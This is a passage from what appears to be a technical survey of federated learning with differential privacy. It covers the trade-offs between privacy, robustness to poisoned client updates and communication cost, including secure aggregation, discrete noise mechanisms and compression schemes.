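The term d/(ε²n) is the error due to local privacy when every client is honest, and it matches the local error that Chen and colleagues give.

The term ηG² is the error that dishonest clients can cause when nobody adds noise. G is the typical distance of honest clients' vectors from their average. If 1% of clients (η = 0.01) send vectors ten times that far away, the aggregator cannot tell whether they are attackers or an unusual but honest minority. Including them moves the average by 0.1G, a squared shift of 0.01G², or ηG².

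The term η/ε² is the additional error from requiring both privacy and robustness. To keep it below a fixed value T, the fraction of dishonest clients, η, must stay below Tε². Halving ε therefore cuts the tolerable fraction to a quarter, for example from 4% to 1%.

The bounds of Cheu and colleagues scale differently: their error η/ε is a distance, so the squared error is η²/ε², and halving ε only halves the tolerable fraction. With η = 1% and ε = 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 under their formula and 1 under the other, though the two formulas' assumptions differ in several ways.

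| | Cheu and colleagues | Allouah and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data of one client | One vector of length at most 1 | r records of any size, with a spread G of at least 1 between clients |
| The guarantee hides | The client's whole input | One record |
| Messages per client | One | Any number |
| Size of ε | Below 1 | At most 1/(4√(2n ln(r + 1))) |
| Squared error from combining privacy and robustness | η²/ε² | η/(ε²r²) |

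The length limit probably explains much of the difference in η. If honest vectors have length at most 1, attackers cannot pass as an honest minority with distant vectors, and 1% of clients can move a noiseless average by at most 0.02.

The original theorem is also narrower than the restated formula. Its conditions on δ cannot hold if a client has only one record, which is the case the restated version describes. It also covers only algorithms with a squared error below about η/100, although its proof gives an error of at least η/16 when G is at least 1. The formula is therefore a better guide to how errors scale than to their size. Allouah and colleagues also present a training algorithm whose error matches the formula up to a logarithmic factor, for training problems with a single, well-defined best solution.

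The conflict is minor for hospitals that hide single records, but it matters much more for phones that hide all the data they hold. With 100 hospitals of 10,000 records each, the theorem applies up to ε ≈ 0.0058. Even at this extremely strict value, η/(ε²r²) is about η/3,400, while ηG² is at least η.

The extra error is noticeable only if the term η/ε² is larger than d/(ε²n), which requires more dishonest clients than parameters. That is unlikely for a keyboard model with 1.3 million parameters. But this comparison assumes an averaging method designed for noisy messages. When client noise is combined with ordinary robust methods such as the median, the error that Allouah and colleagues can guarantee grows by a further factor of d.

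Recent work shows that privacy and robustness help each other when clients trust the server. This fits the e^(kε) argument that a trusted aggregator's clipping and noise limit what dishonest clients can do.

### Poisoned updates hidden in the noise

Many defences against poisoning rely on detecting updates that are unusually long or point in an unusual direction. Local noise makes such updates hard to detect. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients, a million parameters, C = 1 and σ = 5, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every parameter. The length of an honest message is then about 10,000 and varies by about 7, while the update in it has a length of at most 1.

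A dishonest client can add a vector of length 100, which is 100 times the clipping bound, to its noise. This lengthens its message by only about 0.5, far less than the normal variation. Comparing pairs of messages also does little to reveal the attack. If two attackers add the same vector, the similarity between their messages rises by only a tenth of its normal random variation. If 1% of clients add the same vector, they shift the average by 1, which is as much as all the honest clients together could shift it at most.

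A bolder attacker can replace its noise entirely with a vector of norm 10,000 in a direction it chooses. The message has a typical norm, but it shifts the average by 1, while the honest clients' noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1 after averaging. If a trusted aggregator had clipped the same client's update, the client could have shifted the average by at most 0.0001.

With secure aggregation, the aggregator sees only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect individual updates for signs of manipulation. A dishonest client can mask a poisoned update correctly and follow the rest of the protocol without the cryptography revealing the poisoning.

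Experiments support the concern. Li and colleagues found that privacy noise can hide poisoned updates from existing defences. Wang and colleagues found that poisoning can badly degrade models trained with local noise even when the server uses robust averaging. They add that recovery is also harder, because an operator cannot easily ask clients that have used up their privacy budgets to train again.

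### Verified client software

If every client ran the prescribed randomisation, dishonest clients could lie only about their data, and the magnification would disappear. Cheu and colleagues therefore suggest software attestation on the clients' own devices. A 2022 result by Li, Berrett and Yu, which Allouah and colleagues cite, supports this idea by showing that local privacy and robustness do not interfere with each other if attackers corrupt the data only before the randomisation.

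In the survey example, attestation would reduce the shift from 0.2 to 0.02, but it would fail against anyone who can break the device's protection. It also gives the operator some control over which software clients run, which is awkward in a system designed so that clients don't have to trust the operator. Publishing the source code would reduce this problem by letting clients check the approved program.

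### Proofs that an update is within bounds

Zero-knowledge proofs can enforce the clipping bound under secure aggregation, but once clients also add noise, the protection depends on whether the proof covers the update before or after they add it. In the example, each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per parameter and a length of about 50. A limit on the noisy message has to allow for that length, so a dishonest client could send a malicious update of length 50 instead of 1. Proving the bound on the update before the client adds noise would restore the limit of 1, but the client would also have to prove that it did not hide a manipulation in the noise.

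With local noise, limiting the length of messages is almost useless, since honest messages are 10,000 long. The client would instead have to prove that it clipped its update and drew its noise fairly. The noise must be random, so that the client cannot choose it, and secret, so that the aggregator cannot subtract it. Cheu and colleagues mention cryptographic protocols from 2004 and 2006 that achieve this for randomised response and resist the paper's attacks. Those protocols handle simple answers, and doing the same for a million parameters in every round would be much more demanding.

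### Protocols that leave less room for lies

Two protocols can be equally private, and equally accurate when users are honest, but differ greatly in how well they withstand dishonest users. Cheu and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol for counting words.

1. Each user gets a random list of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each word in the dictionary.
2. The user looks up the entry for their own word, randomises it and sends the result.
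3. The aggregator multiplies each user's list by that user's message and averages the results.

If the system generates the lists publicly, a dishonest user controls only a single sign. Letting users generate and send their own lists doesn't change the distribution of the results as long as everyone is honest. But dishonest users can then send any list they like, which increases their combined damage by a factor of √d for a dictionary of d words, or 100 for 10,000 words.

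The protocol for gradients works like the coin-flip survey. The system assigns each client a random public direction. The client determines whether its vector points along that direction or against it, randomises the answer in the same way and sends it. The aggregator multiplies each direction by the sign it received, adds the results and rescales the total. A dishonest client can therefore choose only whether its assigned direction is added or subtracted.

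The table compares how far one client can move the average in a direction of its choice, again with 10,000 clients and a million parameters. The best possible honest average has length 1.

| Arrangement | Push from one dishonest client |
|---|---|
| Aggregator clips the updates and adds the noise | 0.0001 |
| Distributed noise, with a length limit on the noisy message | 0.005 |
| Local Gaussian noise, with a length limit on the noisy message | 1 |
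| Random public directions, ε = 1.1 | 0.0002 on average |

The last two rows have nearly the same ε, so the reduction in a client's influence, by a factor of about 5,000, comes from the choice of protocol. This choice does not reduce accuracy here, because for full-length updates the noise in the average has a length of about 25 with public directions and 100 with Gaussian noise.

This seems the easiest of the available remedies to adopt, since the protocols already exist and need no special hardware. But it cannot beat the bound of η/ε. Some protocols' guarantees also hold only if the attackers commit early. Cheu and colleagues study a protocol that answers many yes-or-no questions at once, using public random numbers to assign each user to a question. Their bound for it requires the attackers to choose which users to corrupt before they see the assignment, since otherwise they could concentrate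 on a single question.

### Robust averaging and its computing cost

Robust averaging limits the effect of outliers. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The guarantees for such simple rules usually depend on the total variance of the clients' messages, which grows with the number of parameters when each client adds noise.

Allouah and colleagues avoid this with a rule called SMEA, short for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. Suppose at most k of the n clients are dishonest. For every group of n − k messages, SMEA finds the direction in which the messages vary most. It then averages the group for which this largest variation is smallest. Honest noise varies about equally in all directions, so attackers who push the same way create extra variation in that direction.

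This rule comes close to the best possible error, but the number of groups it must check grows exponentially. With 100 clients and up to ten attackers, it must check about 17 trillion groups in every round. The experiments used seven clients and a model with 69 parameters.

A later rule, CAF, does not need to check every group, but according to Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, the computation it requires still grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a keyboard model with 1.3 million parameters, that cube is about 2 × 10¹⁸. The computation also grows with the number of attackers the rule has to withstand.

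Another approach is to compute the robust average on encrypted updates, so that the aggregator can drop outliers without seeing any update. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan describe a system that does this for the trimmed mean and matches the accuracy of training without privacy on standard image tasks. For nine clients and a model with 713,000 parameters, one averaging step takes over two minutes, about 110 times as long as a plain average of encrypted updates. Using a random subset of clients cuts this to 39 seconds. This delay may be acceptable for a few hospitals but not for thousands of phones. The finished model still needs noise to be differentially private.

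They conclude that no system can be fully private, robust and efficient against worst-case attackers. The lower bound supports the claim about privacy and robustness, but the claim about efficiency depends on how much computation known algorithms need, so a faster algorithm for robust averaging would weaken it.

### Noise correlated through shared secrets

Clients can also reduce the noise in the average without trusting the aggregator. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) presents CAFCOR, in which clients use shared secret random numbers to add correlated noise to their updates. Much of this noise cancels in the average, as the masks do in secure aggregation. Unlike in secure aggregation, the aggregator receives a usable noisy message from each client, so it can apply robust averaging before updating the model.

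CAFCOR is much more accurate than local differential privacy and approaches the accuracy of central differential privacy, even if dishonest clients collude with the aggregator. Colluding clients can reveal the secrets they share with others, but not those that two honest clients share with each other.

The privacy guarantee is weaker than a local one because it depends on enough honest clients keeping their secrets. Robust averaging also partly prevents the noise from cancelling, because if the aggregator discards one client's message, the matching noise in other clients' messages stays in the average. The experiments went no further than small pictures of clothing, and the averaging step has the same cubic computational complexity as CAF. It is also unknown how accurate a system with shared secrets could be, and whether CAFCOR already reaches that limit.

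## Compressing updates under each trust model

At the usual 32 bits per parameter, an update for a model with a million parameters is 4 megabytes. *cpSGD* (Agarwal, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of about 38 megabytes for a medium-sized language model with over 10 million parameters, which is too much for a phone to upload in every round. *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints* (Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues, 2021) notes that uploads are usually the bottleneck, because every client sends a different update while all of them receive the same model. Random numbers that both sides of a connection know can shorten the messages between them.

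Quantisation rounds every entry of an update to one of a few allowed values, so each entry takes fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the entries. With error feedback, a client stores what compression lost and adds it to its next update.

Most of these methods make random choices, such as which entries to send. These choices can improve privacy only against an adversary who does not know them. Someone who sees only the published model does not know which entries a particular client sent, and this uncertainty can hide the client much as noise does. The aggregator usually does know, because it needs the same random numbers to decode the message. The same compressed message can therefore have a strong privacy guarantee against the public and none against the aggregator.

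### The order of rounding and noise

A client that quantises its update and then adds Gaussian noise loses the compression, because the noisy values need full precision again. Adding the noise before quantising preserves privacy, since rounding a noisy value is post-processing, but it leaves rounding error in the model as well as noise. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (Shiu and Ling, 2026) notes that this extra error does not protect clients from one another.

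With a trusted aggregator, clients can send coarse values, and the aggregator adds the noise to their average. Secure aggregation requires integer-valued noise. With local noise, a client can leave most of the noise out of its message and let the aggregator generate it from a shared seed.

### Random coordinates for a trusted aggregator

An aggregator that will publish only a noisy average does not need every detail of every update, and a scheme that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses this fact. In its simplest form, every entry of an update is either +c or −c and takes one bit.

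1. For each coordinate (a position in the list of parameters), the client decides at random, with probability γ, whether to send its entry. It takes these decisions from a seed that it shares with the aggregator, so it does not have to say which coordinates it sent.
2. The aggregator adds up the entries it receives for each coordinate and divides by γn, the expected number of senders.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to each of these averages.

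Because the entries of real updates vary in size, the client first rewrites its update as a somewhat longer list of numbers, called Kashin's representation, in which no entry is large. It then rounds each entry to +c or −c at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

At γ = 0.1, only a tenth of the clients contribute to each coordinate, so each entry counts ten times as much in the average. If everyone knew which clients had contributed, ρ would be 100 times as large with the same noise. But someone who sees only the noisy average does not know this. As with the random sampling of clients, including each client with probability 0.1 divides a small ε by ten and ρ by 100. The two effects cancel, so the aggregator can add the same noise as it would without compression.

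The cancellation requires the privacy loss for each coordinate to be small, since sampling helps little when ε is large. Compression also adds an error of its own, because the aggregator has only part of each update. With C = 1 and b bits per client, and without constants and logarithms, the squared error of the average is about

d/(nb) + d/(n²ε²).

The first term comes from compression and the second from privacy noise. They are equal at b = nε², so sending more bits than that makes the average only slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also show that no unbiased scheme can reduce the compression error below about d/(nb), even without privacy. If nε is smaller than about √d, the simple scheme needs more than nε² bits. In their fix, the aggregator picks a random subset of about n²ε² coordinates in advance and ignores the others.

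Suppose 100,000 clients train a model with a million parameters, with ε = 1 in each round. Each client needs to send about 100,000 bits, or one bit for every ten parameters, which is 1/320 the size of the uncompressed update. The noise contributes a squared error of 10⁶/10¹⁰ = 0.0001, compared with a squared length of 1 for the best possible average.

Simulations agreed with the theory. With 50 bits per client, the scheme was about as accurate as uncompressed Gaussian noise up to ε ≈ 0.5, for both 500 and 5,000 parameters. Sending one bit per parameter would have taken 10 and 100 times as many bits, respectively.

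This amplification does not protect clients from the aggregator, which knows the seeds and receives the chosen entries without noise, or from a thief who obtains both the messages and the seeds. The seeds must also stay secret from the other clients, so a single public seed would not work. Chen and colleagues mention that secure hardware could run the aggregator's part, which would also hide the seeds from the operator. In Google's 2026 system, though, phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates, so the upload does not grow with the size of the model.

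### A shuffler in place of the trusted aggregator

The same paper also describes a version for an aggregator that clients do not trust. Each client randomises pieces of its update with a local ε of about 1 and sends them through a shuffler.

A shared seed would not work here because it would identify the sender. *Lossless Compression of Efficient Private Local Randomizers* (Feldman and Talwar, 2021) makes this point about anonymous reports in general. Each message therefore has to include the index of its coordinate, which takes about 20 bits for a million parameters.

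The accuracy matches that of a trusted aggregator up to constant and logarithmic factors, but only if the clients spread their messages over about nε² rounds of shuffling. In the example, this requires on the order of 100,000 shuffling rounds and 2 million bits per client for a single training round, which seems impractical. With 500 clients, a single shuffling round gave no gain over local noise once ε reached 0.8.

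### Whole numbers for secure aggregation

Secure aggregation masks work only on whole numbers that wrap around at some modulus m, which was 100 in the earlier example with three clients. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) describes how a client turns its update into such numbers.

1. The client clips its update and divides it by a grid step, so that rounding to whole numbers will not lose too much.
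2. It rotates the update with a matrix and a list of random signs that everyone knows. This spreads the length evenly, so no entry is much larger than the others.
3. It rounds each entry to one of the two nearest whole numbers at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, so the result is right on average.
4. It adds its share of the noise, also in whole numbers.
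5. It reduces every entry modulo m and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The aggregator receives the sum modulo m. It subtracts m from entries above m/2 to recover negative values, undoes the rotation and multiplies by the grid step. The random signs used in the rotation can be public, because the privacy guarantee comes from the noise.

Rounding to a coarse grid distorts the update and can also lengthen it, which requires more noise. If the clipping bound is 1,000 grid steps and the model has a million parameters, rounding typically lengthens an update at the bound to about 1,118 steps, so the noise has to grow by 12%. If a client's rounded update is much longer than this, the client rounds again until the length is acceptable.

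A fine grid produces larger numbers, and if their sum goes beyond the range of m, it wraps around. A larger m prevents this but lengthens every message, since each parameter takes log₂ m bits. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula of Kairouz and colleagues gives an m of about 130,000 for the example with 100,000 clients, or 17 bits per parameter. In their experiments on handwritten characters and on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, fewer than 16 bits per parameter came close to the accuracy of central noise.

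Agarwal and colleagues had combined quantisation and distributed noise in cpSGD three years earlier. They also calculated how many bits secure aggregation adds. If 1,024 clients each send a number from 0 to 15, the sum can reach 15,360, so every client needs 14 bits per parameter instead of 4. That is still 56% fewer than 32 bits (the paper gives 67%).

### Binomial, discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise

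The noise in cpSGD is binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. The sum of several such draws is again binomial, which makes the total noise easy to analyse. But the number of heads cannot exceed the number of flips, so some outputs are possible with a client's data and impossible without it. An observer who sees one of these outputs knows for certain that the client took part. Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, describe this as an infinite privacy loss with a small but non-zero probability. The infinite loss also rules out accounting in ρ.

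Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. It has no such limit and gives the same guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise of equal variance. However, a sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. The difference is negligible if every client's share of the noise spans several grid steps, but it weakens the guarantee if many clients each add very little noise. Standard software packages also had no generator for the discrete Gaussian, and mistakes in a custom one could invalidate the privacy guarantee.

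Skellam noise is the difference between two Poisson random counts. Sums of Skellam numbers are exactly Skellam, and common software can generate Poisson counts. The privacy loss is slightly higher than that of Gaussian noise with the same variance. The excess is less than a millionth if the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5,000 grid steps, five times the clipping bound in the example above. Skellam noise also matched the accuracy of Gaussian noise on the two tasks that Kairouz and colleagues had used.

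Whole-number noise is also useful outside secure aggregation because it avoids the rounding errors that occur when computers store continuous Gaussian noise. These errors can break the calculated privacy guarantee.

### Why all clients have to send the same coordinates

If one client leaves out a coordinate that the others send, their masks for it do not cancel in the sum. Filling the gaps with masked zeros would save no communication, so clients have to agree on a common set of coordinates.

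If each client picks its own b coordinates, other clients are likely to send the ones it omits, and the compression error is about d/(nb). If all clients omit the same coordinates, averaging cannot recover them, and the error is about d/b. To reduce the error to the level of the privacy noise, each client must then send n²ε² bits instead of nε². A choice that the whole group knows also provides no privacy amplification.

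Chen, Choquette Choo and colleagues (2022), in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, prove that about min(n²ε², d) bits per client are both necessary and sufficient. In their method, every client applies the same sparse random projection, rather than picking coordinates, to turn its update into a shorter list whose entries are random combinations of parameters. This works with secure aggregation because adding the shortened lists gives the same result as shortening the sum of the updates.

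Secure aggregation therefore allows less communication only if n²ε² is smaller than d. Under the same condition, the noise vector in a round is longer than the longest possible average update, so compression avoids adding significant error only when the noise already hides most of the detail. Such rounds are common in practice. Google's keyboard models, for example, have used 6,500 phones, σ = 7 and 1.3 million parameters. With 1/σ in place of ε, each phone would need to send about 860,000 bits under secure aggregation, but only about 130 bits to a trusted aggregator for an error of the same order. These figures leave out constants and logarithms and assume independent noise, whereas Google used correlated noise.

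Chen and colleagues reduced messages to under 1.78 bits per parameter in realistic privacy settings without losing accuracy. Message size in earlier schemes grew with d·log(d/ε²).

With n = 100,000 clients, ε = 1 and d = 1 million parameters, n²ε² is 10 billion, far more than d, so there is little to save in the worst case. Chen, Choquette-Choo and Kairouz, in *Communication Efficient Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation and Differential Privacy*, show that matching central accuracy in that case takes at least about d·log(n²ε²/d) bits. That is 13 bits per parameter, not far below the 17 of the discrete Gaussian scheme. Real updates often have most of their length in a few entries, and the same paper uses this to compress them further.

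Secure aggregation can require a lot of communication even without any noise. *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (2022) considers n users who each hold one of d possible items, and a server that estimates how often each item occurs. Suppose 10,000 people each choose one word from a dictionary of a million. Without protection, each person can name their word in about 20 bits. If each person instead sends a masked list of counts for the whole dictionary, they send about 13 million bits. The best possible scheme takes about n·log d, or 200,000 bits per person. This is shorter because at most 10,000 words can occur, but each message still has to be long enough to describe everyone's words together.

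### Why about ε bits are enough with local noise

Local noise allows much shorter messages, because each message can convey only about ε bits of information on the client's data. The rest is randomness, which the client does not need to send if the aggregator can generate it.

The method with random public directions, described in the discussion of manipulation, is the simplest case, since each client sends a single bit. The aggregator knows the direction, but the bit stays private because the client randomises it in secret.

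*Optimal Compression of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to larger ε using minimal random coding.

1. The client and the aggregator generate the same list of N candidate messages from a shared seed. The candidates do not depend on anyone's data.
2. The client gives each candidate a weight, which is the factor by which its own private procedure, such as PrivUnit, would be more or less likely to produce it.
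3. It picks one candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and sends the position in the list.

Sending a candidate's position in a list of N takes log₂ N bits. The weights can vary by a factor of at most about e^ε in either direction, so a list of roughly e^ε candidates, with some margin, is likely to contain good ones. The message length is therefore on the order of ε bits, regardless of model size.

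The seed does not have to be secret, because the client picks the candidate with its own randomness. Compression weakens the guarantee, though. If the client's data change, a candidate's weight can change by a factor of e^ε and the total weight by another e^ε, so the compressed message has a budget of 2ε. To keep the original budget, the client has to start from a noisier procedure with budget ε/2. Alternatively, it can accept a small δ and use a longer list. With ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula for this option gives a 26-bit message with a budget of 5.1.

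The 26 bits identify one candidate in a list of about 64 million. For a model with a million parameters, the client would have to generate 64 million vectors of a million numbers each, which no phone could do in a reasonable time. Shah and colleagues also present a modified version that keeps a budget of exactly ε for PrivUnit and similar procedures. In their tests, it was about as accurate as the uncompressed originals.

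Feldman and Talwar's scheme needs no shared randomness. The client tries random seeds until it finds one whose output suits its data, then sends that seed, which is typically shorter than 1,024 bits. The guarantee assumes that nobody can distinguish the random number generator's output from true randomness, which practical systems already assume. The search takes about e^ε attempts. When ε is large, the client can shorten the search by splitting ε into parts smaller than 1, but this makes the message longer. Feldman and Talwar also found that an earlier method, which sends only about ε·log₂ d bits, had nearly five times the variance of PrivUnit at typical settings.

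### Poisson private representation

Minimal random coding only approximates the noise of the original procedure. The error matters if the operator also wants a central guarantee for the average, because a sum of approximately Gaussian messages is not exactly Gaussian. *Universal Exact Compression of Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this error with Poisson private representation.

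1. The client and the aggregator generate the same endless list of candidates Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on from a shared seed, using a fixed distribution Q.
2. The client secretly draws an increasing series of random times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, like the arrival times of calls at a switchboard.
3. It divides each Tᵢ by P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ), where P is the distribution of its own private procedure. Candidates that fit its data well get earlier times.
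4. It picks the position K at random, with a probability proportional to the adjusted time raised to the power −α, where α is a number above 1.
5. It sends K in a compact code, and the aggregator looks up the candidate Z_K.

The candidate the aggregator finds has exactly the distribution P, as if the client had run its private procedure and sent the full result. The list is infinite in theory, but the client can tell when it has seen enough candidates to stop. An older, non-private version always picks the candidate with the earliest adjusted time. If the aggregator knew both the times and the candidates, that choice would follow directly from the data. Step 4 prevents this by choosing at random.

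If the original procedure has a budget of ε, the compressed one has a budget of at most 2αε, even against an aggregator that knows the whole list of candidates. A smaller α gives a better guarantee but a longer message. The table applies the formulas to a procedure with ε = 1.

| α | Guaranteed ε against the aggregator | Average message length, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 45 bits |
| 1.5 | 3 | 14 bits |
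| 2 | 4 | 10 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 7 bits |

If the client accepts a small δ, setting α extremely close to 1 brings the budget back to almost ε. The client can also choose its own private procedure and budget without telling the aggregator, which only needs to know Q.

The method can also compress Gaussian noise that gives a central guarantee. Each client adds only its share, and the average has the same error as if a trusted aggregator had added the noise. In the example with 100,000 clients and a million parameters, the bound is about 2,600 bits per client at δ = 10⁻⁶. But each client's share of the noise is so small that the guarantee against the aggregator is meaningless, with an ε in the thousands. As usual, the local and central budgets differ by a factor of about √n.

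The client's computing time grows exponentially with the amount of information it sends, so it has to split the update into pieces and compress each one separately. With 400 parameters per piece, the bound for the example rises from 2,600 to about 23,000 bits.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the random-coordinate scheme of Chen and colleagues, using 500 clients and 1,000 parameters. At ε = 1 and 50 bits per client, the new method's squared error was 0.082, about a third lower than the older scheme's 0.123. At ε = 0.5 and 25 bits, it was 22% lower. The new method matched uncompressed Gaussian noise with 400 bits, while the older scheme needed 1,000 bits.

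These figures are for the version that does not split the update into pieces. With pieces of 50 parameters, the error was slightly higher, and compressing 1,000 parameters at ε = 0.05 took 1.3 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, a million parameters would take 22 minutes per round. Smaller pieces are much faster. With pieces of two parameters at ε = 6, compressing 1,000 parameters took 0.013 seconds, or about 13 seconds for a million. Messages with local noise and a small ε are the easiest to compress because they contain little information.

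### Dithered quantisation and who knows the dither

Another way to save bits is to use the rounding error as the privacy noise. This error normally depends on the data and provides no privacy. Dithered quantisation makes it random by adding a shift, called the dither, to the value before rounding and subtracting it afterwards. The client and the aggregator generate the dither from a shared seed.

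Suppose a client holds the value 42.3, rounds to multiples of 10, and uses a dither of 3.1. It subtracts the dither to get 39.2, and sends 40. The aggregator adds the dither back and gets 43.1. To someone who does not know the dither, the error, here 0.8, is a random number between −5 and 5, independent of the client's value.

The aggregator knows the dither, so from the message 40 and the dither 3.1 it can tell that the value lies between 38.1 and 48.1. A client with the value 50 would have sent 50 with the same dither, so the aggregator can distinguish the two values with certainty, and no finite ε holds. If the client sent the same value again with a dither of −4, the message would be 50 and the range would narrow to 41–48.1.

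Gaussian noise is a mixture of uniform errors with different widths, so randomly varying the width of the uniform rounding error can make it Gaussian. This does not help against the aggregator, which also has to know the width. Liu and colleagues conclude that dithering loses its local guarantee unless clients trust the aggregator, add secure aggregation or restrict themselves to special cases such as one-dimensional Laplace noise. In their own method, the aggregator also knows the shared randomness, but part of the randomness stays on the client.

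Shiu and Ling take the first of these routes. Their scheme, CEPAM, assumes a trusted aggregator and a separate source of shared randomness for each client. The client draws new dithers until the rounding error falls within a chosen region, and random changes to this region turn the total error into exactly the Gaussian or Laplace noise that the guarantee requires. The noise protects clients from one another and from users of the finished model. Because rounding adds no error beyond this noise, accuracy improved by 0.8% to 1.1% over several common baselines.

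### Bits and accuracy compared

The table combines results from two papers by Chen and colleagues, one on central noise and one on secure aggregation. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the terms in δ, and applies for ε up to 1 and updates of length at most 1. The example has n = 100,000 clients, ε = 1 and d = 1,000,000 parameters.

| Arrangement | Bits per client | Squared error | Bits in the example | Error in the example |
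|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, trusted aggregator | nε² | d/(n²ε²) | 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| Shuffler | nε² | d/(n²ε²) | 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| Distributed, with secure aggregation | min(n²ε², d) | d/(n²ε²) | 1,000,000 (no saving) | 0.0001 |
| Local | about ε, at least 1 | d/(nε²) | 1 | 10 |

The local message is a million times shorter than one with a bit for every parameter, but a single round of these messages gives a worse estimate than ignoring them. An aggregator that simply guessed that the average was zero would have a squared error of at most 1, a tenth of the local error. With the local messages, the aggregator has to estimate a million parameters from a total of only 100,000 bits. To reach the central error of 0.0001 in one round, it would need 10 billion clients, more than the world's population.

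The omitted factors are large but do not change this comparison. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the textbook rule for Gaussian noise gives a central error of about 0.003 instead of 0.0001, and the local error also grows. Including the logarithms changes the bit counts by different amounts. Secure aggregation needs 13 to 17 bits per parameter in the example, and the shuffler needs about 20 bits for each entry it transmits.

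In the table, a trusted aggregator needs 100,000 bits. Secure aggregation needs 130 to 170 times as many, and the shuffler needs about 20 times as many. The gap for secure aggregation would be wider for a bigger model. The extra bits hardly matter for a hospital with a fast connection, but they may determine whether an update from a phone on a home network arrives in time.

### Letting the data choose the coordinates

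The schemes above choose coordinates at random. Much of the work on compression without privacy instead uses top-k sparsification, in which each client sends its k largest entries and their positions. Xu and colleagues (2025) give 0.3% as an example of the share of entries kept. For a million parameters, that is 3,000 entries, each with 32 bits for the value and 20 bits for the position. The total is 156,000 bits, about 1/200 of the full update.

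The positions depend on the client's data, so they need protection too. In the model that counts words, for example, they can reveal what someone typed even if the values are pure noise. Xu and colleagues cite an attack that inferred the labels of a client's training data from the positions alone.

A trusted aggregator can still use top-k if it clips the shortened updates and adds noise to every coordinate of the sum, including those that no client sent. If it added noise only to the coordinates that clients sent, the published result would reveal which ones they had chosen. A client that adds local noise can safely select the largest entries afterwards, because this is post-processing. But in the earlier example, each entry of the update was around 0.001 and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so the largest entries would be those with the most noise. FedSel avoids this by choosing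 a coordinate with a private procedure, which uses part of the privacy budget.

With secure aggregation, clients would also have to choose the same positions, but according to Xu and colleagues, different clients' largest entries rarely overlap. Some systems let the server choose positions with the help of public data, and others combine all clients' positions into one long list, which takes extra communication. Using the same random positions for every client is simpler but tends to give less accurate models than top-k.

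Clover uses three servers belonging to different organisations. Each client encodes the positions of its entries as a compact permutation, then splits the permutation and the values into secret shares. The servers restore the positions and add up the updates without seeing any client's positions or values, and each server adds noise before they reveal the total. Clover was about as accurate as DP-FedAvg without sparsification.

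Xu and colleagues compared Clover with a standard cryptographic method for hiding positions, using 100 updates with 100,000 parameters, of which 1% were non-zero. With Clover, the servers exchanged up to 1,602 times less data and did up to 12,041 times less computation, and clients sent about a third less data. Adding checks against a server that breaks the protocol multiplied the traffic between servers by about 2.7 and their running time by up to 3.7, but added almost no client communication. However, clients have to trust that the organisations do not work together.

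### Old data in error feedback

Top-k always drops the small entries, so its errors do not average out, and a parameter with a small but steady change may never move. Error feedback solves this by accumulating the dropped values until they are large enough to send. However, error feedback can also let private data influence updates beyond the limits that the privacy accounting assumes.

Suppose a client clips its update to a length of 1 and sends entries with a combined length of 0.6. The unsent remainder has a length of 0.8. If the client clips its next update and then adds the remainder, the result can reach a length of 1.8. If the client sends all of it, ρ for that round would be 3.2 times the stated value. Clipping after adding the remainder restores the limit, but it may also cut off part of the remainder.

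With that order, a client-level guarantee still holds, because the accounting already allows for any message up to the clipping bound, whatever data went into it. A record-level guarantee may fail because DP-SGD counts a record only in the steps whose random batch contained it, while a remainder without noise can carry that record's influence into many later messages. The calculation for random sampling then no longer applies.

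Mohammadi and colleagues write that local differential privacy rules out biased compressors such as top-k, because these break the independence between rounds. This seems too strict for a client that adds noise before compressing. The part of the update that compression drops is then already private, so sending it in a later round is post-processing. The privacy risk is greatest in schemes that add noise after compression, which save the most bits, because there the dropped part has no noise.
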